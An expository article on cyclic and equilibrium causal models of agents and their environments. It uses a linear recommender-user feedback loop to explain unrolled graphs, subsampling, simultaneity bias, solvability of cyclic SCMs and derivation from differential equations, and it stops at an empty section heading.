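# Cyclic and equilibrium causal models of agents and their environments

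## Why is an agent's feedback loop hard to draw as a causal graph?

A causal model describes how the variables in a system affect one another, and people can use it to work out what would happen if they changed one of them. Epidemiologists, economists and computer scientists usually draw the model as a graph, with a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. In the standard theory, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed, the graph is acyclic, meaning that no path of arrows leads back to its starting point.

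Agents are hard to represent in this kind of graph because they act on their surroundings, which then supply their next observation. An agent here is anything that chooses actions based on what it observes, such as a person, a firm or a learning algorithm. For example, a video platform's recommender picks content to suit a user's interests, and the content changes those interests. A graph with one node for interests and another for content therefore needs arrows in both directions. Researchers have several ways to handle this, and the choice matters because they also use these graphs to work out which parts of the world an agent has a reason to influence.

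### Equations, arrows and decisions

A causal graph is based on a structural causal model (SCM). *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) defines an SCM by four parts: the variables that the model explains, the background variables (or disturbances) that it leaves unexplained, a probability distribution over the disturbances, and a function for each explained variable. This function, called a structural equation, determines the variable's value from its direct causes and the disturbances. The equation has a direction, since the right-hand side produces the left. The graph has an arrow from X to Y whenever X appears in the equation for Y. An arrow means only that Y may depend on X, so leaving an arrow out is the stronger assumption.

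An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves the other equations unchanged. This differs from observing that X equals x, and the two can give very different results, as in a clinic that Bareinboim and colleagues describe. Physicians there give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of patients and treatment 1 to everyone else. Old age prevents recovery, and treatment 1 lowers the chance of recovery by some amount, say 0.1. Giving everybody treatment 0 would cure 40% of them, and giving everybody treatment 1 would cure 30%. Yet in the clinic's records, nobody on treatment 0 recovers, while 37.5% of those on treatment 1 do.

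The equation that an agent supplies to a causal model is its decision rule, the function or probability distribution that turns what it observes into an action. A policy is a collection of such rules, one for each decision. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) represents decision problems with a graph called a causal influence diagram. Decision nodes stand for the agent's choices, utility nodes for what it tries to maximise, and chance nodes (which the paper calls "structure nodes") for everything else. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) draws these as squares, diamonds and circles respectively. An arrow into a decision is an information link, which shows what the agent can see when it chooses. A decision node has no equation until the agent picks a rule. Once the rules are filled in, the diagram becomes an ordinary structural causal model (SCM). By definition,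 a causal influence diagram has no cycles.

### A recommender and its user

Let $S$ be a user's interest in some topic and $A$ the intensity with which a recommender shows content about it, both measured as deviations from an average level. Suppose that

$$A = aS + U_A, \qquad S = bA + U_S,$$

with $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.8$. The disturbances $U_A$ and $U_S$ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. One more unit of interest brings half a unit more content, and one more unit of content brings 0.8 units more interest. $U_A$ collects whatever else moves the recommender, such as a batch of new videos, and $U_S$ whatever else moves the user, such as a conversation with friends. The equation for $A$ is the recommender's decision rule. The equation for $S$ belongs to its environment.

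Researchers simulate much fuller versions of this model. In *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025), for example, each piece of content has a stance, watching it shifts the user's opinion, and the recommender uses the user's watch time and reactions to choose what to show next. The two linear equations here leave out most of that, but a reader can check every number by hand.

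The graph has an arrow from interest to content because $S$ appears in the equation of $A$, and an arrow from content to interest because $A$ appears in the equation of $S$. These arrows form a cycle, so an acyclic graph cannot contain both.

A feedback loop also makes the model harder to solve. In an acyclic model, one can start with the variables that have no causes in the graph and follow the arrows, so each draw of the disturbances gives exactly one value for every variable. In the loop, $A$ and $S$ depend on each other, so neither can be computed first. Solving their equations together often gives unique values, but not always. Bongers, Peters and colleagues (2016), in *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models*, point out that a cyclic model may have no solution or several, and that an intervention can turn a model with a unique solution into one without a unique solution.

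An influence diagram has the same problem. If $A$ is a decision with an information link from $S$, the arrow from $A$ back to $S$ creates a cycle, which the definition does not allow. This rules out some useful questions. Everitt and colleagues test whether an agent would gain from observing a variable by adding an information link from that variable to the decision. They have to restrict the test to variables that the decision does not affect, because otherwise the new link would create a cycle. The test therefore cannot be applied to the user's interest, which the decision affects.

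The cycle may come from how the variables are defined. *The Case for Time in Causal DAGs* (Reisach, Weichwald and colleagues, 2025), a paper on directed acyclic graphs (DAGs), starts from the principle that causes precede their effects. It follows that two variables can form a cycle only if at least one of them refers to more than one moment. In the paper's example, taking aspirin relieves a later headache, and a headache is a reason to take aspirin later, so the undated variables "aspirin" and "headache" have arrows both ways. If the variables are instead aspirin at nine o'clock and headache at ten, there is only one arrow, from aspirin to headache. Similarly, "interest" in the equations above combines Monday's interest, which drew the content, with Tuesday's, which the content produced.

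*Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2026) reaches a similar view of systems that follow well-behaved differential equations, treating a same-time loop as the projection of a process in time. It still accepts cyclic models for static or equilibrium descriptions whose equations are solvable. Accepting them seems right, because a researcher who has only monthly averages has only undated variables to work with.

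### Unrolling the loop

Where dates are available, the obvious remedy is to use them. Give each variable a separate copy for each time step:

$$A_t = aS_t + U_{A,t}, \qquad S_{t+1} = bA_t + U_{S,t+1}.$$

The recommender sees today's interest and chooses today's content, and today's content shapes tomorrow's interest. Over three steps the graph is a chain:

$$S_1 \to A_1 \to S_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to A_3.$$

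There are six nodes and five arrows, every arrow points forward, and each node has its own disturbance. This is the unrolled graph.

We can now compute all its variables in order. If the disturbances are zero and $S_1 = 1$, then $A_1 = 0.5$, $S_2 = 0.4$, $A_2 = 0.2$, $S_3 = 0.16$ and $A_3 = 0.08$. Each full turn of the loop multiplies interest by $ab = 0.4$.

Interventions also have dates. Setting the content to 2 for one day, do($A_1 = 2$), leaves $S_1$ at 1 because changing the content cannot affect earlier interest. $S_2$ rises to 1.6, and $S_3$ falls to 0.64 as the recommender returns to its usual rule. If the platform instead fixes the content at 2 every day, $S_2$ and $S_3$ are both 1.6. The undated do(A = 2) does not distinguish between these two interventions.

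The chain is close to a Markov decision process, the standard model of repeated choice in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. In this model, the next state of the world depends only on the current state and the current action. Bareinboim and colleagues write one out as an unrolled SCM, using a shop's inventory. The manager sees the day's stock, decides whether to reorder and earns a profit that depends on both. The stock and the order, together with chance, determine the next day's stock.

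The inventory has a reward every day, but the recommender's chain has none. The chain also has no arrow directly from each state to the next, so interest on one day affects interest on the next only through the content recommended. Modelling a user with a memory would require an extra term, $cS_t$, giving $S_{t+1} = cS_t + bA_t + U_{S,t+1}$. A Markov decision process also normally leaves the action for the agent to optimise, whereas the running example sets it with a fixed rule. Adding daily clicks as utility nodes and removing the equation for $A_t$ would turn the chain into a decision problem that an influence diagram can represent.

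Published diagrams often unroll a single turn of the loop with little comment. For example, a recommender diagram that Kenton and colleagues take from Everitt and colleagues has one node for a person's initial opinion ($S_1$ in the notation used here), one for the recommended content ($A_1$) and one for the person's opinion after seeing it ($S_2$).

### What unrolling costs

The modeller has to choose the time step, which could be a day, a session or a single video, because the two undated equations don't specify one. *Physics-constrained differentiable causal discovery of constitutive mechanisms through boundary value problems* (2026) addresses the same problem in materials, where damage reduces stress and stress drives damage. It allows feedback as long as every loop passes through at least one lag.

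The rule does not fix which arrow gets the lag, and the choice can greatly change the correlation between interest and content. In the example above, only the arrow from content to interest has a lag, and the long-run correlation between same-day interest and content is about 0.57. If the recommender also works from yesterday's data, so that $A_{t+1} = aS_t + U_{A,t+1}$, the unrolled graph splits into two separate chains, one through $S_1$, $A_2$ and $S_3$ and the other through $A_1$, $S_2$ and $A_3$. Same-day interest and content then have a correlation of zero if the starting values are independent, even though the undated graph is the same in both cases.

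Same-day arrows are somewhat suspect. Butler, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) warn in *One Thing Leads to Another*, a tutorial on finding causes in time series, that apparent same-time causation often means the data were sampled too infrequently. A recommender may well respond within milliseconds, so the arrow from $S_t$ to $A_t$ is reasonable. But if the user's interest also shifts within the day, a small loop reappears inside each time step, and removing it requires a shorter step.

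Shorter time steps add variables to the graph. Over $T$ steps the example has $2T$ nodes and $2T - 1$ arrows, so a year of daily steps needs 730 nodes, or 73,000 with a hundred topics. Butler and colleagues call the full graph intractable for all but the shortest series and describe two ways of compressing it.

A window graph shows just enough consecutive time steps to contain every lag. It is adequate if the same equations hold at all times, but that is doubtful for a recommender. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) models the loop with repeated retraining on users' choices. If retraining changes $a$, a window graph drawn before retraining no longer describes the loop afterward.

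The other is the summary graph, called the "rolled graph" in *CITS* (2025), a method for neural recordings. It has one node per series and an arrow wherever one series affects another at any lag. According to *Orientability of Causal Relations in Time Series using Summary Causal Graphs* (2025), researchers in various fields specify this graph from background knowledge. For the recommender, it consists of $S$ and $A$ with an arrow each way, so compressing the graph brings back the cycle.

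Another difficulty is that data often arrive more slowly than the loop turns. *Causal Discovery from Subsampled Time Series Data by Constraint Optimization* (Hyttinen, Plis and colleagues, 2016) analyzes what happens when a researcher sees only every $u$-th step. An arrow in the recorded graph then stands for a path of $u$ arrows in the true one. If a variable at a skipped step affects two others, it becomes a hidden common cause of both. In the paper's example, one variable influences an outcome only through a third variable. Someone who ignored the skipped steps might conclude that they must intervene on both of the other variables to control the outcome, when intervening on one would be enough.

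This problem is severe in brain imaging, *RnR* (2025) explains, because scanners record at longer intervals than those at which neural processes run. Knowing the sampling rate does not solve it. Hyttinen and colleagues cite a 2013 proof by Danks and Plis that even unlimited data, at a known and small rate, generally leave several structures that could be the true one.

In the running example, the effect of recorded content on the next recorded interest falls from 0.8 to $0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.32$ if a researcher records every second day instead of daily. With weekly records, it falls to $0.8 \times 0.4^6$, or about 0.003, and the researcher would need roughly half a million records to distinguish it from zero. The same-day link between interest and content would still be plainly visible.

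Weekly snapshots can hide a feedback loop, but weekly averages can preserve it. Averaging the unrolled equations over seven days almost exactly recovers the undated pair: average content is 0.5 times average interest plus noise, and average interest is 0.8 times average content plus noise and a small term from the ends of the week. *On the Three Demons in Causality in Finance* (2024) reports that linear processes in general look like same-time causation when each data point averages enough steps. However, *The Granularity Paradox* (2026) recalls a 1976 result of Tiao and Wei that aggregating over time can make a purely one-way influence look like feedback.

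Some of what subsampling loses can be recovered. *Causal Discovery from Subsampled Time Series with Proxy Variables* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm that identifies the entire causal structure from subsampled series without assuming a particular form for the equations. It uses a variable's later, recorded value as a proxy for its value at a skipped step. The proxy must still depend on the skipped value, and in the running example that dependence shrinks to 0.4 of its size with every turn, so weekly records would leave very little of it.

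The last drawback of an unrolled diagram is its finite horizon, which leaves out all later effects. If $A_1$ is raised by one unit and the recommender then follows its rule, interest rises by 0.8 the next day, 0.32 the day after, and 0.128 the day after that, for a total of 1.33 over all future days. A diagram that ends at $S_2$ includes 60% of this total. If the recommender reacted more strongly, with $a = 1.125$, 90% of the change would carry over each time around the loop, and the same diagram would include only 10% of the total.

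The horizon can also be part of the objective. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models users who decide whether to click by weighing their average enjoyment over $K$ steps against how far their opinion at step $K$ has moved from where it began, so changing $K$ changes their goal. If the horizon is infinite, a sum of rewards may grow without limit, so modellers usually use averages or discount later rewards.

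### Keeping the loop

One quick way to remove the cycle is to merge $S$ and $A$ into a single node. *Feedback, condensation and induced confounding* (2026) notes that this is always possible, but that the merger doesn't specify what the merged node computes. A worse problem for present purposes is that the graph no longer separates the agent from its environment.

Two other representations keep the loop and change what the variables stand for. A cyclic or equilibrium model leaves out time and treats the undated equations as conditions that all hold once the loop has settled. It is meant for questions about lasting changes, such as where the user's interest ends up if the platform holds the content at a given level permanently. The other, which Kenton and colleagues use, keeps the graph of ordinary variables acyclic and allows loops only between mechanisms, the rules that produce those variables.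 In the running example, the mechanisms are the recommender's rule, with its coefficient $a$, and the user's way of reacting, with its coefficient $b$. If the platform retunes $a$ whenever $b$ changes, an arrow runs from the user's mechanism to the recommender's. If users also change how they react once they notice the new rule, another arrow runs back. Such a graph is meant to show whether the recommender would have adopted a different rule if its users had responded differently to what it showed them.

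## What does a causal model with a cycle mean?

The undated equations of a cyclic structural causal model (SCM) describe a possible state of the system only if some set of values satisfies all of them at once. A theory of cyclic models must therefore also cover cases with no such set or more than one.

### Equations without solutions

Bongers, Forré and colleagues (2021), in *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables*, keep the usual ingredients of an SCM, with independent disturbances, and collect all the structural equations in a single function $f$. A solution is a pair of random variables $(X, E)$ such that $E$ has the distribution specified for the disturbances and

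$$X = f(X, E)$$

with probability one. Cycles are possible because $X$ appears on both sides.

Most authors treat the random variables $X$ as part of the model. Bongers and colleagues leave them out because an intervention can produce equations with no solution. If a model had to include its solution, the result of such an intervention would not be a model. Under their definition, an intervention always produces another SCM, whether or not that SCM has a solution.

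A causal model with a cycle can have no solution or more than one. Let $A$ and $S$ be 0 or 1, with no disturbances, and suppose the recommender shows a topic exactly when the user is interested in it, so $A = S$. A contrary user is interested in a topic exactly when the recommender leaves it out, so $S = 1 - A$. Together the equations give $A = 1 - A$, which neither 0 nor 1 satisfies. An impressionable user is interested in whatever appears, so $S = A$, and both $A = S = 0$ and $A = S = 1$ satisfy the equations. So does any random mixture of the two, because a solution only needs $A$ and $S$ to agree with probability one. The model is therefore compatible with any probability of interest from 0 to 1.

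The intervention do(A = 1) removes both problems. It replaces $A = S$ with $A = 1$, so the only solution is $S = 0$ for the contrary user and $S = 1$ for the impressionable user. A cyclic model can therefore determine the outcome of an experiment even when it does not determine the state of the system without intervention.

Intervening on a model with exactly one solution can also leave it with none, or with two. Suppose the platform sends a notification whenever it shows the topic, so $N = A$, and the user is interested only when exactly one of the two arrives, so $S = 1$ if $A \neq N$ and $S = 0$ otherwise. The recommender still follows $A = S$. Since $A$ and $N$ always agree, the only solution is $A = N = S = 0$. Under do(N = 1), the user is interested exactly when the topic is not shown, like the contrary user, and there is no solution. Under do(N = 0), the user is interested exactly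 when the topic is shown, like the impressionable user, and there are two solutions.

### Solving the recommender's loop

The running example has none of these problems. Substituting $A = 0.5S + U_A$ into $S = 0.8A + U_S$ gives $S = 0.4S + 0.8U_A + U_S$, and therefore

$$S = \frac{U_S + 0.8U_A}{0.6}, \qquad A = \frac{U_A + 0.5U_S}{0.6}.$$

Each draw of the disturbances gives one value for interest and one for content. For instance, if $U_S = 0.6$ and $U_A = 0$, then $S = 1$ and $A = 0.5$.

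Suppose an analyst has records of content and interest for many users and regresses $S$ on $A$. The slope is the covariance of the two divided by the variance of $A$:

$$\frac{(0.8 + 0.5)/0.36}{(1 + 0.25)/0.36} = \frac{1.3}{1.25} = 1.04.$$

An experiment gives a different number because do(A = α) removes the recommender's equation. The user's equation becomes $S = 0.8\alpha + U_S$, so one more unit of content raises interest by 0.8. Users who happen to see content at level 2 have an average interest of 2.08, but average interest would be 1.6 if the platform set everyone's content to 2.

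The difference comes from the recommender's rule. A conversation with friends raises $U_S$, which raises interest, and the recommender then shows more content. Users who see a lot of content therefore tend to have been interested for other reasons. The covariance of $A$ and $U_S$ is $0.5/0.6$, and dividing it by the variance of $A$ gives 0.24, the gap between 1.04 and 0.8. Economists call this simultaneity bias. More data will not remove it, since the calculation already uses the exact variances.

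How large the bias is depends on why content varies. If $U_A$ has variance $v_A$ and $U_S$ has variance $v_S$, the slope is

$$\frac{b v_A + a v_S}{v_A + a^2 v_S}.$$

The slope approaches the true effect, $b = 0.8$, when nearly all the variation comes from the recommender's side, such as from batches of new videos. When it all comes from the users' side, the slope is $1/a = 2$, which is the inverse of the slope in the recommender's rule and contains no information about how users react to content.

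Raising $U_A$ by one unit, with the recommender's rule still in force, gives a third number, a rise in interest of $0.8/0.6 = 1.33$. This equals the total over all future days in the unrolled chain, because the content can still respond to the interest it creates. The intervention do(A = α) prevents that response. An analyst who wants "the effect of content" has to decide which of these changes the platform would make.

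Any linear model works the same way. Collect the variables in a vector $x$, the coefficients in a matrix $B$ and the disturbance terms in a vector $u$:

$$x = Bx + u, \qquad x = (I - B)^{-1}u.$$

The solution is unique exactly when the matrix $I - B$ has an inverse. For the recommender, with $x = (A, S)$,

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.5 \\ 0.8 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad (I - B)^{-1} = \frac{1}{0.6}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

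Intervening on a variable means replacing its row of $B$ with zeros and its entry of $u$ with the chosen constant. If all the eigenvalues of $B$ are smaller than 1 in absolute value, the inverse $(I - B)^{-1}$ equals the infinite sum $I + B + B^2 + \dots$, where $B^k$ gives the effects that travel along $k$ arrows. In the example, a unit disturbance to interest changes interest by 1 directly, by 0.4 through one trip around the cycle, by 0.16 through two, and so on, for a total of $1/0.6$.

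An inverse can exist even when this sum does not converge. If the recommender reacted much more strongly, with $a = 2$, then $ab = 1.6$ and the equations would still have exactly one solution, but the daily chain would move away from it. A unique solution therefore does not guarantee that a real process will reach it. At $a = 1.25$, where $ab = 1$, no inverse exists. The equations then have a solution only if $0.8U_A + U_S = 0$, which has probability zero for continuous disturbances.

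An intervention can take a linear model to this breaking point. In their 2016 paper, Bongers and colleagues give the example

$$X_1 = X_2 + E_1, \qquad X_2 = X_1 + X_3 + E_2, \qquad X_3 = -X_1 + E_3.$$

One could read $X_1$ as content, $X_2$ as interest and $X_3$ as novelty, which wears off as content increases. The fall in novelty cancels the direct effect of content on interest, so $X_2 = E_2 + E_3$, and the other two variables can then be solved for. Holding novelty at 1 stops the cancellation. Content must then equal interest plus noise, while interest must equal content plus 1 plus noise, and no values satisfy both equations. Also fixing interest, with do($X_2 = 1$), restores a solution.

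### Simple models

Guaranteeing an answer for every intervention requires a condition on parts of the model as well as on the whole. An SCM is uniquely solvable with respect to a set of variables $O$ if, for almost every value of the disturbances and every value of the variables outside $O$, the equations for $O$ have exactly one solution. The condition must cover parts of the model because intervening on every variable outside $O$ leaves only the equations for $O$ to solve. The notification model is uniquely solvable as a whole but not with respect to $A$ and $S$, so setting $N$ can leave the equations for $A$ and $S$ with no solution or more than one.

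Bongers and colleagues call an SCM simple if it is uniquely solvable with respect to every subset of its variables. All acyclic SCMs are simple. For cyclic ones, they prove that it is enough to check single variables and the sets in which every variable can reach every other along arrows that stay inside the set. In the recommender's model, these are $A$, $S$ and the pair $\{A, S\}$, so the model is simple whenever $ab \neq 1$. Nonlinear models are harder to check. *Constraint-based Causal Discovery for Non-Linear Structural Causal Models* (2018) gives one sufficient condition for well-behaved solutions, which is that every cycle is contractive. Roughly, going around the loop must shrink any difference between two starting values, as the factor of 0.4 does here.

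Simple SCMs keep most of what makes acyclic models convenient. Any intervention on a simple SCM gives another simple SCM, with a unique probability distribution for its variables. The same holds for marginalisation, which means removing some variables from the model while keeping all its predictions about the rest. In an acyclic model one does this by substituting equations into one another. In a cyclic model one substitutes the solution of the part to be removed. Suppose the platform has a promotion budget $P$ that adds to content, so $A = 0.5S + P + U_A$, and that watch time is $W = S + U_W$. Solving the loop and substituting gives

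$$W = \frac{0.8P + 0.8U_A + U_S}{0.6} + U_W.$$

The loop has become a single arrow from budget to watch time, with a coefficient of 1.33. A manager who only sets budgets and measures watch time can use this equation and ignore the loop. But the manager can't use it to predict what happens if the platform fixes the content directly, because content is no longer in the model.

Counterfactuals, which are questions about what would have happened to the same user under a different action, are also well defined. To answer one, Bongers and colleagues copy every equation for the imagined world and give the copy the same disturbances as the original. For a user with content 1 and interest 2, the equations imply $U_A = 0$ and $U_S = 1.2$, so if the platform had held this user's content at 0, interest would have been 1.2. Using the regression slope instead would give 0.96.

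Chen, Zoeter and Mooij (2024), in *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Latent Selection*, extend the list to selected data, such as records that include only users who stayed on the platform. They show how to turn a model with such a filter into an ordinary SCM for the people who remain, and prove that a simple SCM stays simple. However, the new model generally gives wrong predictions for interventions on any variable that influences the selection, directly or indirectly. In the recommender's loop, content influences interest, so if staying depends on interest, both variables influence staying, and the new model would generally give wrong predictions for interventions on either.

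### Outside the simple class

A model can fail to be simple and still be useful. Bongers and colleagues use a textbook market, in which demand $Q_D$ falls with the price $P$, supply $Q_S$ rises with it, and the price moves until the two are equal. They write the condition for the price as

$$P = P + (Q_D - Q_S).$$

The price appears in its own equation and cancels out, so this equation alone does not determine the price from demand and supply. The whole system still has a unique solution, and counterfactuals can also make sense. Suppose a government has fixed the supply, the price is 10, and each increase of 1 in the price lowers demand by 2 units. Had the government supplied 4 more units, the price would have been 8.

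If an intervention sets both demand and supply, no price satisfies the equation when the two amounts differ, and every price does when they are equal. The price therefore cannot be removed from the model, because no SCM containing only demand and supply matches the full model under all interventions. Such an SCM always has a solution when both variables are set, but the full model has none if the values differ.

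The arrows can also stop matching the causal relations. In an example from the same paper, $X_1$ is random noise and the other equations are

$$X_3 = X_3, \qquad X_4 = X_3, \qquad X_2 = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } X_1 = X_3, \\ X_2 + 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

No number equals itself plus one, so every solution has $X_3 = X_1$ and hence $X_4 = X_1$. Setting $X_1$ therefore also sets $X_4$. Yet the graph has no directed path from $X_1$ to $X_4$, since the only arrow out of $X_1$ goes to $X_2$, and $X_2$ affects only itself. The equation for $X_3$ does not determine its value, but the equation for $X_2$ does, against the direction of the arrow from $X_3$ to $X_2$. Someone reading the graph in the usual way would wrongly conclude that intervening on $X_1$ cannot affect $X_4$.

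This cannot happen in a simple SCM. If intervening on one variable changes the distribution of another, the graph must contain a path of arrows from the first to the second. However, such a path does not guarantee an effect, even in a graph without cycles. Let $X_1$ and $E_2$ be independent fair coin flips with values $-1$ and $1$, and let $X_2 = X_1E_2$. There is an arrow from $X_1$ to $X_2$, but $X_2$ is a fair coin flip whatever value $X_1$ has, so no experiment on $X_1$ would reveal the arrow.

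### Many solutions, or none

If a model has no solution, it is often best to suspect the model. The contrary user's behavior makes sense once the variables are dated: the recommender shows the topic, the user loses interest, the recommender drops it, and the interest returns. This process never settles, so the undated equations have no solution. Having several solutions is less reason to doubt a model, since a real system may have more than one resting state, just as a game may have more than one equilibrium. Researchers have developed ways to reason about such models without first making them simple.

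One approach is to describe all the solutions without choosing among them. Halpern's *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning* gives rules of inference for models without feedback, models whose equations have unique solutions, and models with arbitrary equations. The two basic kinds of statement are that something holds in every solution after a given intervention, and that it holds in at least one. For the impressionable user, content and interest agree in every solution, while interest equals 1 in only some. After do(A = 1), interest equals 1 in every solution. The contrary user's model has no solutions without an intervention, so any statement about "every solution" is true of it, even contradictory ones, and one has to check separately that a solution exists. This approach doesn't assign probabilities to the solutions, so it can't express that a user is more likely than not to end up interested,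 unless the disturbances determine the outcome.

Peters and Halpern (2021), in *Causal Modeling With Infinitely Many Variables*, drop the equations altogether. Their generalised structural-equations model is a function that takes the values of the disturbances and an intervention, and returns a set of outcomes. The only requirement is that the outcomes match the intervention. For example, $A = 1$ in every outcome of $do(A = 1)$. The modeller can also exclude some interventions and leave their results unspecified.

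Their main reason is that uniqueness can fail even without a cycle. Take infinitely many binary variables with $X_1 = X_2$, $X_2 = X_3$ and so on. No variable depends on itself, but the variables can all be 0 or all be 1. Processes in continuous time have a similar structure, because every moment has an earlier one and so the chain of causes has no first link. The unrolled recommender avoids this problem only because it has a first day and separate steps.

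The extra freedom is also useful in finite models. Suppose the platform knows that an impressionable user starts with no interest and stays that way unless somebody intervenes. It wants a model whose only outcome without intervention is $A = S = 0$, but in which setting either variable to 0 or 1 brings the other to the same value. No SCM on these two variables can do this, because the responses to interventions force the equations to be $A = S$ and $S = A$, which also allow $A = S = 1$. In a generalised model, we can list the desired outcome for each intervention directly.

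The drawback is that the entries of the list are not connected to one another. The modeller must supply the result of each intervention or derive it from something else, such as a differential equation, whereas in an SCM a few equations determine the results of all interventions, including ones nobody has tried. Peters and Halpern also acknowledge that their models have no graph in general, so the do-calculus (Pearl's rules for working out the effects of interventions from a graph) does not apply. They prove that the models are exactly as expressive as causal constraints models, an earlier proposal for systems at equilibrium, and argue that their own definition is much simpler.

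A third approach keeps the equations and adds a rule for assigning probabilities to the solutions. Ferradini, Gitton and Vilasini (2025), in *Cyclic functional causal models beyond unique solvability with a graph separation theorem*, take their rule from quantum teleportation, but it has a simple description. Cut the loop at one variable and guess that variable's value at random. Compute the other variables from the guess, then compute the variable itself, and keep the run only if the result equals the guess. The distribution of the runs that survive is the answer. The authors prove that it does not depend on where one cuts the loop. In a formula,

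$$\Pr(x) = \frac{\sum_u p(u)\,\mathbf{1}[x \text{ solves the equations for } u]}{\sum_{x'}\sum_u p(u)\,\mathbf{1}[x' \text{ solves the equations for } u]},$$

where $u$ stands for the disturbances and the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. The denominator is the average number of solutions. For a model with unique solutions it equals 1 and the formula gives the usual distribution. For the impressionable user, each of the two solutions gets probability 1/2. For the contrary user no run survives, and the probabilities remain undefined. The framework also has its own rule for reading independences off the graph, called p-separation.

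This approach covers only variables with finitely many values, so it does not apply to the recommender's linear equations. A more serious problem is that discarding runs can change the distribution of the disturbances. In one of the paper's examples, two binary inputs $X_3$ and $X_4$ are independent, and a loop between $X_1$ and $X_2$ has two solutions when the inputs are equal and none when they differ, so the rule keeps only the runs in which they are equal. If each input is 1 with probability 0.1, then both are 1 in $0.01/0.82$, or about 1.2%, of the remaining runs, and both are 0 in the rest. The two inputs are now perfectly correlated and each equals 1 much less often, even though no arrow leads from the loop to either of them. Bongers and colleagues would say that this model has no solution, because its equations have no solution for some inputs that occur with positive probability.

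The even split for the impressionable user is also hard to justify as a prediction. The solution a real user ends up in depends on where the process began, which the undated equations do not specify. For example, if the platform starts by showing nothing and the user starts with no interest, nothing in the equations would move them to the other solution.

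## When does an equilibrium model predict interventions correctly?

Finding out whether a real system reaches a solution of a cyclic model, and which one if there are several, requires a model of how the system changes over time. Differential equations work well for this because they give each variable's rate of change at every moment, so the modeller does not have to choose a time step.

### From rates of change to structural equations

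Mooij, Janzing and Schölkopf (2013), in *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models*, derive an SCM from a system of differential equations without random noise. For the recommender, let

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -S + bA + U_S, \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} = -A + aS + U_A,$$

where the disturbances $U_S$ and $U_A$ now stay constant over time for any one user. Interest moves toward $bA + U_S$, faster the further away it is, and content moves toward $aS + U_A$ in the same way. If the unit of time is a day and the content does not change, interest covers about 63% of the remaining distance each day.

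When the system is at rest, both rates are zero. Setting them to zero and rearranging gives $S = bA + U_S$ and $A = aS + U_A$, the cyclic SCM of the running example.

An equation with zero on one side does not show which variable to solve it for, so Mooij and colleagues label each equilibrium equation with the variable whose rate of change it came from. An intervention on content replaces the equation labelled $A$ and leaves $S = 0.8\alpha + U_S$. Replacing the other equation by mistake would leave $\alpha = 0.5S + U_A$, which would imply that one more unit of content raises interest by 2 instead of 0.8.

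The intervention do(A = α) here means holding content at α permanently from the start. It can be pictured as a controller that pushes content back whenever it strays from α, in the limit of an infinitely strong push. The SCM is supposed to predict the values at which the other variables settle.

Predicting interventions correctly requires two kinds of stability. The first concerns single variables. If we hold a variable's direct causes at any constant values, the variable must settle at one value, wherever it started. That value, as a function of the causes, is its structural equation. Mooij and colleagues call a system with this property structurally stable. They also allow other variables to be held fixed at the same time. The recommender is structurally stable for any $a$ and $b$. It would not be if interest did not tend to fade, with $dS/dt = bA + U_S$, because interest would then rise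 or fall forever at almost any fixed level of content.

The second kind of condition requires the whole system, after the intervention, to settle at the same state from every starting point. If it does, and the system is structurally stable before and after the intervention, then the SCM has a unique solution under the intervention, and the system settles at that solution.

A system that settles when left alone may stop settling when somebody intervenes. Bongers and colleagues' example of content, interest and novelty shows this if we turn its equations into rates of change in the same way. The three variables settle when left alone. If the platform holds novelty at 1 and the disturbances are zero, interest and content eventually both rise by half a unit a day, without limit. The cyclic equations have no solution in this case, so a modeller who tries to solve them can at least see that something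 is wrong.

### A solution that the loop never reaches

Sometimes there is no warning. To see when the recommender's loop settles, look at how far $S$ and $A$ are from the values that solve the equations. These gaps evolve according to the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & b \\ a & -1 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose eigenvalues are $-1 \pm \sqrt{ab}$. The gaps shrink to zero if both eigenvalues have negative real parts, which happens exactly when $ab < 1$. With $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.8$, the eigenvalues are about $-0.37$ and $-1.63$, and the slower part of any gap halves every 1.9 days.

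Now let $a = 2$, so that $ab = 1.6$, the case in which the daily chain moves away from the equations' only solution. That solution is

$$S = -\frac{U_S + 0.8U_A}{0.6}, \qquad A = -\frac{U_A + 2U_S}{0.6}.$$

One eigenvalue is now $+0.26$, so in continuous time, too, almost every starting point leads away from the equilibrium. Suppose $U_S = 0.6$ and $U_A = 0$, perhaps because the user's friends keep talking about the topic. The equilibrium solution is $S = -1$ and $A = -2$, so the model predicts that the friends' enthusiasm leaves the user less interested than average. In the differential equations, a user who starts at the average level becomes more interested, the recommender responds with more content, and both interest and content grow without limit, eventually by 30% a day. In reality, something such as the number of hours in a day would stop the growth, but the linear equations do not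 include such a limit.

The same SCM still predicts the effects of some interventions correctly. If the platform holds content at α, interest settles at $0.8\alpha + 0.6$, as the model predicts. If somebody could hold interest fixed, content would also settle at the predicted level. The model is a simple SCM because $ab \neq 1$, so simplicity does not guarantee that a system reaches the model's solution.

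The equilibrium equations alone don't determine whether a system will settle to their solution, because different processes can have the same equations. If interest adjusted ten times as fast, the SCM would not change. Suppose a recommender strongly cuts back whatever the user likes, with $a = -2.5$, so that $ab = -2$. With the same SCM, the loop spirals in to its solution in continuous time, but in the unrolled daily chain each turn multiplies the gap from that solution by $-2$, so interest swings more and more widely.

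### Interventions that vary in time

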